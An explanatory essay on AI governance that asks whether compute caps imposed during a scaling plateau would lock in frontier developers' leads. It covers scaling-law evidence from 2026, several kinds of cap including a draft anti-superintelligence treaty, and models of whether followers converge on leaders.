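# Would compute caps during an AI scaling plateau freeze the leaders' advantage?

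## Compute caps, scaling plateaus and the developers behind the leaders

A compute cap is a binding limit on the computation that may go into AI models. It can apply to a single training run, a developer or a whole country. Supporters mainly want caps to hold back the most capable systems until methods for controlling them catch up. The developers that train those systems are the leaders, and any developer or country behind them is a follower. A cap near the level the leaders have already reached would prevent some of their future growth, but followers can see it as a rule that keeps them behind.

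That complaint would be somewhat weaker during a scaling plateau, a period in which more training compute brings little further capability. A leader could no longer extend its lead simply by using more compute, and a follower might catch up without exceeding the cap. Measurements from 2026 mostly indicate that AI has not reached such a plateau.

### What a cap would count

Compute here means the computation used to train or run a model. The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

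Much of that total goes into pretraining, in which developers feed the model a vast amount of text and code in small pieces called tokens. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard rule of thumb for the compute required, C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, puts the same run at about 30.8 million chip-hours on 16,000 chips, or about eighty days of continuous training.

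A freshly pretrained model predicts text well but does little else reliably. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the later stages of training as ways of eliciting capabilities that pretraining has already put there. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Since late 2024, this method has produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Running a finished model, which is called inference, also uses a little compute for each answer, and reasoning models use more because their chains are long.

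Regulators chose compute largely because it is easier to control than the other inputs to a model. A frontier training run needs a very large power supply and thousands of advanced chips that few companies can make, whereas a better algorithm can be sent by email. A developer can also calculate the FLOP of a run before it starts, but nobody can list a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists.

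Compute is still only a proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Pachocki would rather limit perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, who posts as Tenobrus and thinks this "directionally much better than just compute", since efficiency gains appear to account for much of the recent speed-up. But perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that they train on different data and cut text into tokens differently, and that figures from OpenAI's rivals are not available. Counting operations is easier, but also disputed. Lu observes that "FLOPs" once referred to arithmetic in one number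 format and has become loose shorthand for the work that a model's design implies.

### Three claims that go by the name of a plateau

People who say scaling has plateaued may mean that loss falls more slowly per unit of compute, that pretraining alone yields smaller gains than it used to, or that AI progress as a whole has stalled. These claims need different evidence, and a compute cap would work differently depending on which is true.

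Diminishing returns in loss are the least controversial. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining reduces it. The scaling law that Lu restates has the form L ≈ E + K·C^(−κ), where L is loss, C is compute, E is a floor that reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, K is a constant, and κ is a small exponent that sets how fast returns diminish. With κ at 0.063, the value in Lu's illustration, ten times the compute removes about 14% of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 60,000 times the compute.

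So each further unit of compute does improve models less. But this was equally true when models were improving fastest, because the law has always had the same shape. Developers moved down the curve by spending far more and by making computation cheaper. Lu argues that they must keep making it cheaper, because under a power law the curve never goes flat, but moving further down it becomes unaffordable unless hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient. He cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency on an image-recognition task doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

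A plateau in pretraining is a stronger claim. It would mean that developers' biggest runs no longer produced noticeably better base models (models before the later stages of training), perhaps because suitable data or money had run short. Products could still improve through reinforcement learning and more computation at inference. AI progress as a whole would stall only if those methods also stopped producing gains.

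### The plateau case and the measurements of 2026

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025), a short paper from December, makes a fairly bold case for a plateau. It draws an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points around 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 around 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla summarizes the gain at the upper end as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase.

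Much of this flattening comes from the measure itself. Percent correct has a maximum, and Shukla's curve levels off near 95%. The successor to a model that already scores 90% has almost no room to show improvement, even if it is much better at things the test leaves out. The fit also rests on only two models, and the compute figures for both are rough. Shukla puts the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 6ND rule with 15 trillion tokens gives about six times as much, and he cites no source for his figure for Anthropic's Claude. His argument concerns only scale, and he expects AI to keep improving through inference, architecture and training after the pretraining stage.

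A test on which models already score near the maximum cannot show whether progress has stalled, so a scale with no maximum is more useful. The AI research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the leading non-reasoning models before and during that period. A straight line fits the period well. Epoch fitted it to record-holders up to June 2026, and extending it to early September gives about 165. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

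Small differences on this index are not very reliable. Scores for the same model differ by about a point between Epoch's own pages, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates them. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change of pace to April 2024 and put the rates before and after it at 8 and 15 points a year. No version of the scores shows the frontier levelling off.

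In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, which seems right for 2026. But thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ very little on the same graph. On this measure, OpenAI did go through something close to a pretraining plateau. Over the same period its models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index, which thezvi attributes almost entirely to reasoning models and other work after pretraining.

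That episode is the best available example of why the three claims should be kept separate. It also suggests that signing a long agreement because a line is flat would be risky. A follower that accepted a cap in late 2025 because it believed bigger base models no longer mattered would have seen the line turn downward within months.

OpenAI's figures also have limits. The philosopher Toby Ord, as thezvi reports, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that the sample is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. More important for a compute cap, the graph plots loss against date rather than against FLOP. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. So we can't tell from the data whether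 a unit of compute reduces loss more than it used to, or whether the company simply bought far more compute.

Sources disagree about whether progress in 2026 was faster than before or equally fast, but neither of the two readings here is consistent with a plateau. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a more modest reading, in which OpenAI doubled its pace once, in 2024, and Anthropic did so once, in late 2025. Both jumps may reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, followers that have not yet made the same change might still have a doubling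 to come.

The sceptics' better evidence comes from ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks inside real companies than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap between forecast and practice is growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These findings are good reasons to discount the more excited forecasts, but they are weaker evidence of a standstill, since a model can fall short of an employee and still be improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an internal source with an interest in the result, estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

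There is therefore no general plateau in 2026, but one could still come. Efficiency gains could slow, and pretraining could flatten again on its own, as it apparently did for most of three years. OpenAI expects log-perplexity to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, whose height nobody knows, but says the smaller gains would then correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. In that case, the gap in what models can do could widen even while the loss curve is flat, and a follower would be wrong to find the curve reassuring.

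### Who the followers are, and the puzzle

Every model that has held the record on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Among the followers, Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba come nearest to the frontier, and American export controls restrict their access to the best chips. Smaller firms in the United States and elsewhere have less money and fewer chips than the leaders. Some of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have influence and some AI capacity but no developer at the frontier. They include France, home of Mistral AI, and the United Arab Emirates, whose Technology Innovation Institute built the Falcon models.

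The dispute over compute caps is loudest between the United States and China. American critics say caps would hand China the lead, while Chinese critics say they would preserve America's. One agreement could hardly do both, and the critics seem to have different agreements in mind. The Americans assume that their own companies would stop while Chinese laboratories carried on, whereas the Chinese assume that everyone would stop at a level only American companies have reached. Either outcome would matter less if returns to compute were flat, because neither the country that kept training nor the country that had already trained the most would gain much from it.

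## Whom different kinds of compute cap bind

"A cap at the frontier" can mean several different rules, and the effect on followers depends at least as much on how the parties word the limit as on the number they choose. Suppose governments settle on 10²⁷ FLOP. They could make that the largest run anyone may train, or they could let the leader stay at 10²⁷ and hold everyone else to the level they had reached by the day of signing. A follower at 10²⁶ could grow tenfold under the first rule but not at all under the second.

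### Uniform ceilings

A uniform ceiling limits everyone to the same maximum size of training run. If the parties set it at the leader's present level, it constrains only the leader at first. Followers keep scaling up until they reach the ceiling, which shrinks the leader's advantage in the size of its runs.

How fast it shrinks depends on the follower. As an illustration with invented figures, take a leader that trains at 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower that trains at 10²⁶, and a ceiling of 10²⁷. The follower has to multiply its compute by ten. If its compute grows by a factor g each year, that takes ln 10 ÷ ln g years:

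- about 1.4 years at fivefold growth
- about 2.1 years at threefold growth
- about 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. A follower that has less money, or that can't get enough chips because of American export controls, might increase its training compute much more slowly.

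The slower follower still does better with the ceiling than without it. Suppose there is no ceiling, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. After 2.1 years, the follower has fallen from a tenth of the leader's compute to about a twenty-ninth. With the ceiling, it has caught up by then. Without a ceiling, even a follower that matched the leader's growth would stay at a tenth of its compute. A uniform ceiling at the frontier therefore mostly helps followers catch up, at least in the size of their training runs. But followers still need their own chips, power and money, and one whose compute grows only 1.5-fold a year would take 5.7 years to catch up, longer than the time since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

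### Standstills

A standstill holds each party at the compute level it has already reached, so it binds everyone from the first day. In the example, the leader stays at 10²⁷ and the follower at 10²⁶, and the leader keeps its tenfold advantage however many chips the follower buys later. A developer that has never trained a large model is allowed almost no compute. The Chinese complaint that a cap would preserve America's lead applies strongly to a standstill but hardly at all to a uniform ceiling.

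A standstill in compute can even lengthen the lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, because the follower also progresses more slowly. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year. If leader and follower use the same algorithms and the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, its effective compute (operations adjusted for efficiency) grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold advantage amounts to a lag of about ten months. Once compute stands still, only the threefold gain from algorithms remains, and the same advantage amounts to about 2.1 years.

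Holding each party at its present level also poses a practical difficulty that a uniform ceiling avoids, because inspectors have to know that level and developers seldom publish it. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true number is between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fourfold range. Existing law wouldn't settle the matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews European, American and British rules among others, finds no independent technical means of checking the training compute a developer reports. A developer that expected a standstill would have a reason to overstate its past runs, or to rush through a very large one before the signing date. Under a uniform ceiling, inspectors need only check that new runs stay below the limit.

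### Ratio caps

Under a ratio cap, the parties choose a fixed proportion for their unequal allowances, as the naval powers did for battleships in 1922. A standstill also fixes a proportion, but it keeps the one the race has already produced.

That choice can leave a follower much better off than a standstill would. If the leader is held at 10²⁷ and the follower is allowed half as much, 5 × 10²⁶, the leader has to stop growing on the first day. The follower can still grow fivefold before it stops at half the leader's level, which takes a year if its compute grows at the frontier's recent pace. The parties could also raise both allowances on a timetable, keeping the proportion the same. Either way, the lead shrinks to the agreed size and stays there for as long as the agreement lasts, so a follower that accepts is agreeing in writing to remain second.

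The size of the lead depends on what the negotiators count. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares companies' total spending on compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu would therefore get very small shares if compute were allotted in proportion to each company's spending. They might do better if it were allotted in proportion to each country's, since China also has much richer developers, but Beijing would then have to decide which companies could use the national allowance, and it could give most of it to one laboratory.

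### Limits on total computing capacity

A limit on the size of a training run leaves a leader with a lot of compute for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A limit on total capacity would apply to all of this compute.

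*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a FLOP cap, which gives each developer a budget of operations for a set period, from a hardware cap, which restricts the chips it may have. If every developer got the same budget or the same number of chips, the richest would hit the limit first, as they would under a uniform ceiling on training runs. But equal caps would burden them more, because a ceiling only stops a leader from training anything larger, while an equal hardware cap at a follower's level would force it to switch off or sell chips it already owned.

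Freezing each country's capacity at its present level would also be a standstill, and China would start from a low base. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China, about one in eighteen. The real share may well be higher, since hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China. Even so, a national freeze would restrict Chinese developers much more than American ones.

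A freeze on national capacity might not hold back the American leaders for some time, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it. These companies could keep growing under a frozen American total by taking over chips that other American users now run. Chinese developers could do the same at home, but from a much smaller stock. So the freeze could slow AI as a whole and still let the leading laboratories extend their lead.

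### The limits proposed so far

A cap below the frontier restricts the leaders and any follower whose training runs already exceed it. Developers further back can increase their compute until they reach the cap, and after that everyone's new models use the same amount.

A training cap set far below the frontier restricts the leader's future models more than a cap at the frontier would, but it also does more to protect the leader's existing advantage, unless the parties agree to retire or share the old models. If the agreement lets owners keep running those models, the leader keeps systems that nobody else may now build. Under a cap at the frontier, a follower can eventually train something as large as the leader's best model. Under a cap far below it, followers can catch up only through better algorithms. If efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take nearly six years before a run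 of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today.

Proposed caps on training runs differ by up to a thousandfold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find a numerical limit in four; the others deal mainly with verification. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would ban them above 10²⁵. Two other 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would require licences from 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. All four apply the same thresholds to everyone. At least for training runs, none of them contains the standstill that Chinese critics describe.

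Published estimates of training compute show which developers each cap would have restricted. The estimates for Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and Doubao-pro come from Epoch AI, and those for the DeepSeek models come from Scher and colleagues.

| Model and developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | over | over | under |
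| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | over | over | under |
| Doubao-pro, ByteDance | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | over | over | under |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | over | under | under |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | over | under | under |

A limit of 10²⁴ would have stopped both the leaders and the Chinese followers. ByteDance had already exceeded 10²⁵, but DeepSeek could have more than doubled its largest run in the table and stayed under that limit. A limit of 10²⁷ would not have stopped any developer in the table. The gap between the two countries is uncertain because Chinese developers may have trained larger models than Doubao-pro without publishing enough for an estimate.

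These estimates are also old. The largest run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, dates from the middle of 2025. If the frontier has kept growing fivefold a year since then, it passed 10²⁷ around the end of that year. A ceiling that was above every known run when it was proposed may therefore be below the frontier now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the same problem about the compute thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting in the European Union's AI Act and in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked. Those thresholds stay the same while frontier training compute doubles about every six months. If negotiations over a compute cap are slow, a ceiling set at the frontier can be below it by the time anyone signs.

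The proposals for a 10²⁷ FLOP cap also include speed limits, which could matter more than the cap itself. Koopmanschap and Barten record a maximum of 10¹⁹ operations per second in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ in *Keep the Future Human*, equal to the peak rate of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. At 10¹⁹ operations per second, a training run would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days without interruption. If the speed limit covers all the hardware behind a run, that total is less than a tenth of the cap and well below what xAI used for Grok 4. At 10²⁰, the same ninety days would allow about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the cap.

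### A draft treaty with a limit below the frontier

Scher and colleagues have written the most complete of these proposals, with a full treaty text and commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such a system, perhaps for decades.

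The rules on training have three bands:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, the treaty bans new training runs.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train without permission.

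Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The treaty counts operations by their half-precision equivalent or their raw total, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching number formats. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto them.

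Scher and colleagues set the ban just below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve before or after the treaty takes effect. Their limit is a guess about safety. It would also put leaders and followers on equal terms in new training, though they did not choose it for that reason.

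Existing models get a separate limit. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published weights that no treaty could recall. Owners could keep running these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP in a single run, which is about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Without that rule, a leader could keep improving an old model from far above the cap on new ones while everyone else started again below it. A developer might try to combine several runs, but any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from both sets of inspectors. The leader would keep its best closed models as they slowly went out of date, and followers would keep the best open-weight ones.

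A limit on compute alone wouldn't stay effective for long. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below even the monitoring line. A single discovery can also sharply reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced it about sevenfold. Low caps wouldn't do much to prevent such discoveries either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* checked a catalogue of past innovations against hypothetical caps. A cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, ruled out only about half of them, as did a cap of eight H100s.

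The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, and better ways to design and make AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The leader can't legally extend its advantage in methods, but a follower loses its cheapest way of making up for having less hardware. If the leader had kept a good method secret, the follower presumably couldn't legally look for it.

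The draft comes much closer to freezing hardware than training. The United States and China could jointly limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. Sales of finished chips between members would normally go ahead. Both powers would have to approve each sale of chip-making equipment, and research into better manufacturing would stop. China could probably buy chips that American export controls now deny it, but its own chip industry would have to stay roughly where it was. Koopmanschap and Barten find limits on chip production in only one other of the eight proposals, the white paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

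Scher and colleagues think a trailing state would sign the treaty mainly out of fear. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, no position in the race is worth anything. They expect other countries to join once governments understand the danger. They also offer more ordinary inducements. Members may own, make and buy AI chips under supervision, and may keep using today's AI, while countries outside the treaty face an embargo on chips and chip-making equipment. Sanctions would follow if the embargo wasn't enough, and as a last resort the treaty allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence.

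China would also get the same veto as the United States on the council that runs the agreement, and the same power to inspect and refuse training runs, although it trails in AI. Other states would have no vote on amendments unless the two powers admitted them to the council. The authors acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they estimate that this lead was small. If the United States had paused alone in 2025, they say, the nearest Chinese company might have caught up in around six months.

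That offer is a good one for a government that already shares the fears of Scher and colleagues, but they concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. A follower that thinks superintelligence is far off would see equal limits on new models, a formal say if the follower is China, and a lasting disadvantage in chips and existing closed models. The United States might see little need to offer even that much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the United States could control frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while.

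A member must give a year's notice before leaving, and in that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A follower that joined to gain time and then left would therefore be further behind than when it signed.

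## Whether flat returns close the gap between leaders and followers

A standstill or a ratio cap preserves the leader's advantage in compute. If returns are flat enough, though, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute could be nearly as good, and an unequal allowance would put the follower at little disadvantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that "meek" models, which developers train on small, fixed budgets, will catch up in capability even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially.

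### The case for convergence

The argument starts from a scaling law for pretraining, L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, which has the same form as Lu's but is much steeper. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss (the part above the floor of 1.7), compared with 14% under Lu's law. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

If a leader trains with 10²³ FLOP and a follower with 10²², the leader's loss is 1.991 and the follower's is 2.116, a difference of 0.125. If both train with ten thousand times more compute, at 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the leader still has ten times as much as the follower, but the difference in loss falls to 0.030, about a quarter of what it was.

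In the paper the leader's advantage in compute also grows. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Leader and follower share both gains. Only the leader also spends more each year. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing by the hardware gain leaves a factor of 3.57 for spending. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. If both start from the same compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

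ΔL = 1070·(3.9^t·C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070·(14^t·C₀)^(−0.155)

At first the leader's loss falls faster and the gap widens. The gap then narrows because the leader has removed most of the loss that compute can remove, while the follower's loss is still falling. If both start at 10²⁰ FLOP, which the paper assumes $1,000 will buy, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending roughly 340,000 times as much as the follower.

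The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. The leader's later spending matters less. Gundlach and colleagues also model a leader whose investment stops growing after five years, which fixes the ratio between leader and follower much as a standstill would. In the example, the gap after ten years is then about 0.06 instead of 0.09. If loss is the measure that matters, a cap would neither help nor hurt the follower much.

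Followers that only want to run a good model catch up sooner than those that want to train one. The paper uses an estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year. Each year, a user with a fixed budget can run a model about nine times as large, until they are running the best model there is. This assumes that someone has trained a suitable model and lets others use it.

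Gundlach and colleagues check their theory against scores on MMLU-Pro, the broad test in Shukla's plateau argument. Models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens closed in on the best models overall. But when the researchers grouped models by number of parameters, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

A difference of 0.030 is also less negligible than it looks. Their paper gives a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The formula yields about 21 tokens for a difference of 0.125 and about 88 tokens, a short paragraph, for 0.030.

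They are least sure the argument holds when models learn from something other than a fixed body of human text. There is a limit to how well a model can predict text, but reinforcement learning can teach skills the text never contained. Much recent progress has come from work after pretraining, so this exception covers much of what leaders and followers now compete over.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

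A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including all three people who wrote the original paper, corrected the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They accept that the difference in loss shrinks, but show that other reasonable measures of the same models can give the opposite result.

Their first theorem concerns bounded measures, which have a maximum, such as percent correct. The gap on these measures always closes in the long run, because leader and follower approach the same limit and the leader just gets there earlier. If a measure is unbounded and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

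Very little grows as slowly as log log C. Going from 10¹³ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises it by about 0.7, and raising it by another 0.7 would take 10⁵² FLOP. It marks the boundary between measures on which the gap closes and those on which it widens because compute grows exponentially. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the follower's 3.9-fold, the logarithm of the leader's compute eventually settles at about 1.9 times the logarithm of the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap stays constant on a measure that grows exactly like log log C.

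Reliability and the length of tasks a model can complete both grow faster than this. Fogelson and colleagues measure reliability by the number of nines, so going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. They convert loss to success rates by treating a task as a series of independent steps and using the reducible loss to estimate the chance of failing at each one. The table applies this method to the tenfold lead above, with one token per step.

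| Training compute | Reducible loss | Chance of getting one step right | Steps in a task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, 10²² FLOP | 0.416 | 65.9% | 1.7 |
| Leader, 10²³ FLOP | 0.291 | 74.7% | 2.4 |
| Follower, 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.100 | 90.5% | 6.9 |
| Leader, 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.070 | 93.3% | 9.9 |

The leader's advantage in success on a single step falls from 8.8 percentage points to 2.8. The follower's reducible loss is 1.43 times the leader's in both pairs, because ten raised to the power 0.155 is 1.43 regardless of the starting point on the curve. The leader can therefore always complete tasks 1.43 times as long, and its advantage in steps grows from 0.7 to 3.0. Real tasks are less tidy because models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but the arithmetic shows how a leader's advantage can shrink in single-step success while growing in task length.

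Under a standstill, the follower narrows the gap in absolute loss but not in relative loss or time. With a fixed tenfold compute ratio and algorithms that improve threefold a year for everyone, the difference in loss shrinks by about 16% a year and halves roughly every four years. The ratio of reducible losses stays at 1.43, and the lag stays at the 2.1 years worked out earlier. A standstill is somewhat better for the follower than an open race. Fogelson and colleagues' boundary assumes that the leader's compute advantage keeps growing, but when the ratio is fixed, the gap in nines persists without widening.

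Long-run convergence may also come too late to influence a decision about a treaty. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. They start a leader and a follower together at GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the follower advance at 55% of the leader's speed. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 33 percentage points around the beginning of 2027 and falls to 13 points by the beginning of 2030. By then the leader's time horizon is about 320 hours and the follower's is about eight. They describe these as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, but a government deciding in 2027 would see the gap near its widest, even on the measure where it later narrows.

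The assumption that leaders and followers share algorithmic progress may also be optimistic. Leaders can keep methods secret, which slows followers down, although in theory the gap on bounded measures still closes as long as some progress reaches everyone. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. Fogelson and colleagues say this doesn't change their classification of measures. Under a standstill, however, each such discovery would help the developer with the larger allowance more, so its effective advantage could grow even though the ratio of allowances in the treaty stayed the same.

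### What a firm, a military and a government would measure

In Fogelson and colleagues' paper, one software engineer checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch of work, while another wants to hand the same AI the longest task it can manage. The first will eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, because the success rate on each stretch can't exceed 100%. The second will keep noticing the difference between the leader's model and a follower's.

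Many firms that buy AI seem to be of the first sort. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Models rated within 150 points of the leader on a public leaderboard handled 70% of the tokens in their matched data. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, a count that gives less weight to those with little traffic, rose 2.7-fold. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but its customers evidently don't all insist on the best model.

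Firms that sell AI have more reason to care about rank. If each customer gives its whole contract to the best bidder, the leader can win every time, even as its advantage shrinks towards zero. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's, but China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Most Chinese developers give away their best models, which may explain much of that difference. Even so, a follower couldn't assume that nearly matching the leader's capability would bring it nearly as much income.

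A military would care about results against an opponent, where a gap can persist even after it has closed by other measures. In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the gap between engines has effectively closed when they play humans, but the phone still loses to a better engine. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments on board games in which playing strength grows as a power of training compute, and the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two players' strengths. If ten times the compute doubled a player's strength, the leader would win two games in three at 10²³ FLOP against 10²², and the same share at 10²⁷ against 10²⁶. Gundlach and colleagues concede that their argument may not apply to this sort of competition, though they note that returns could flatten again as players approach perfect play.

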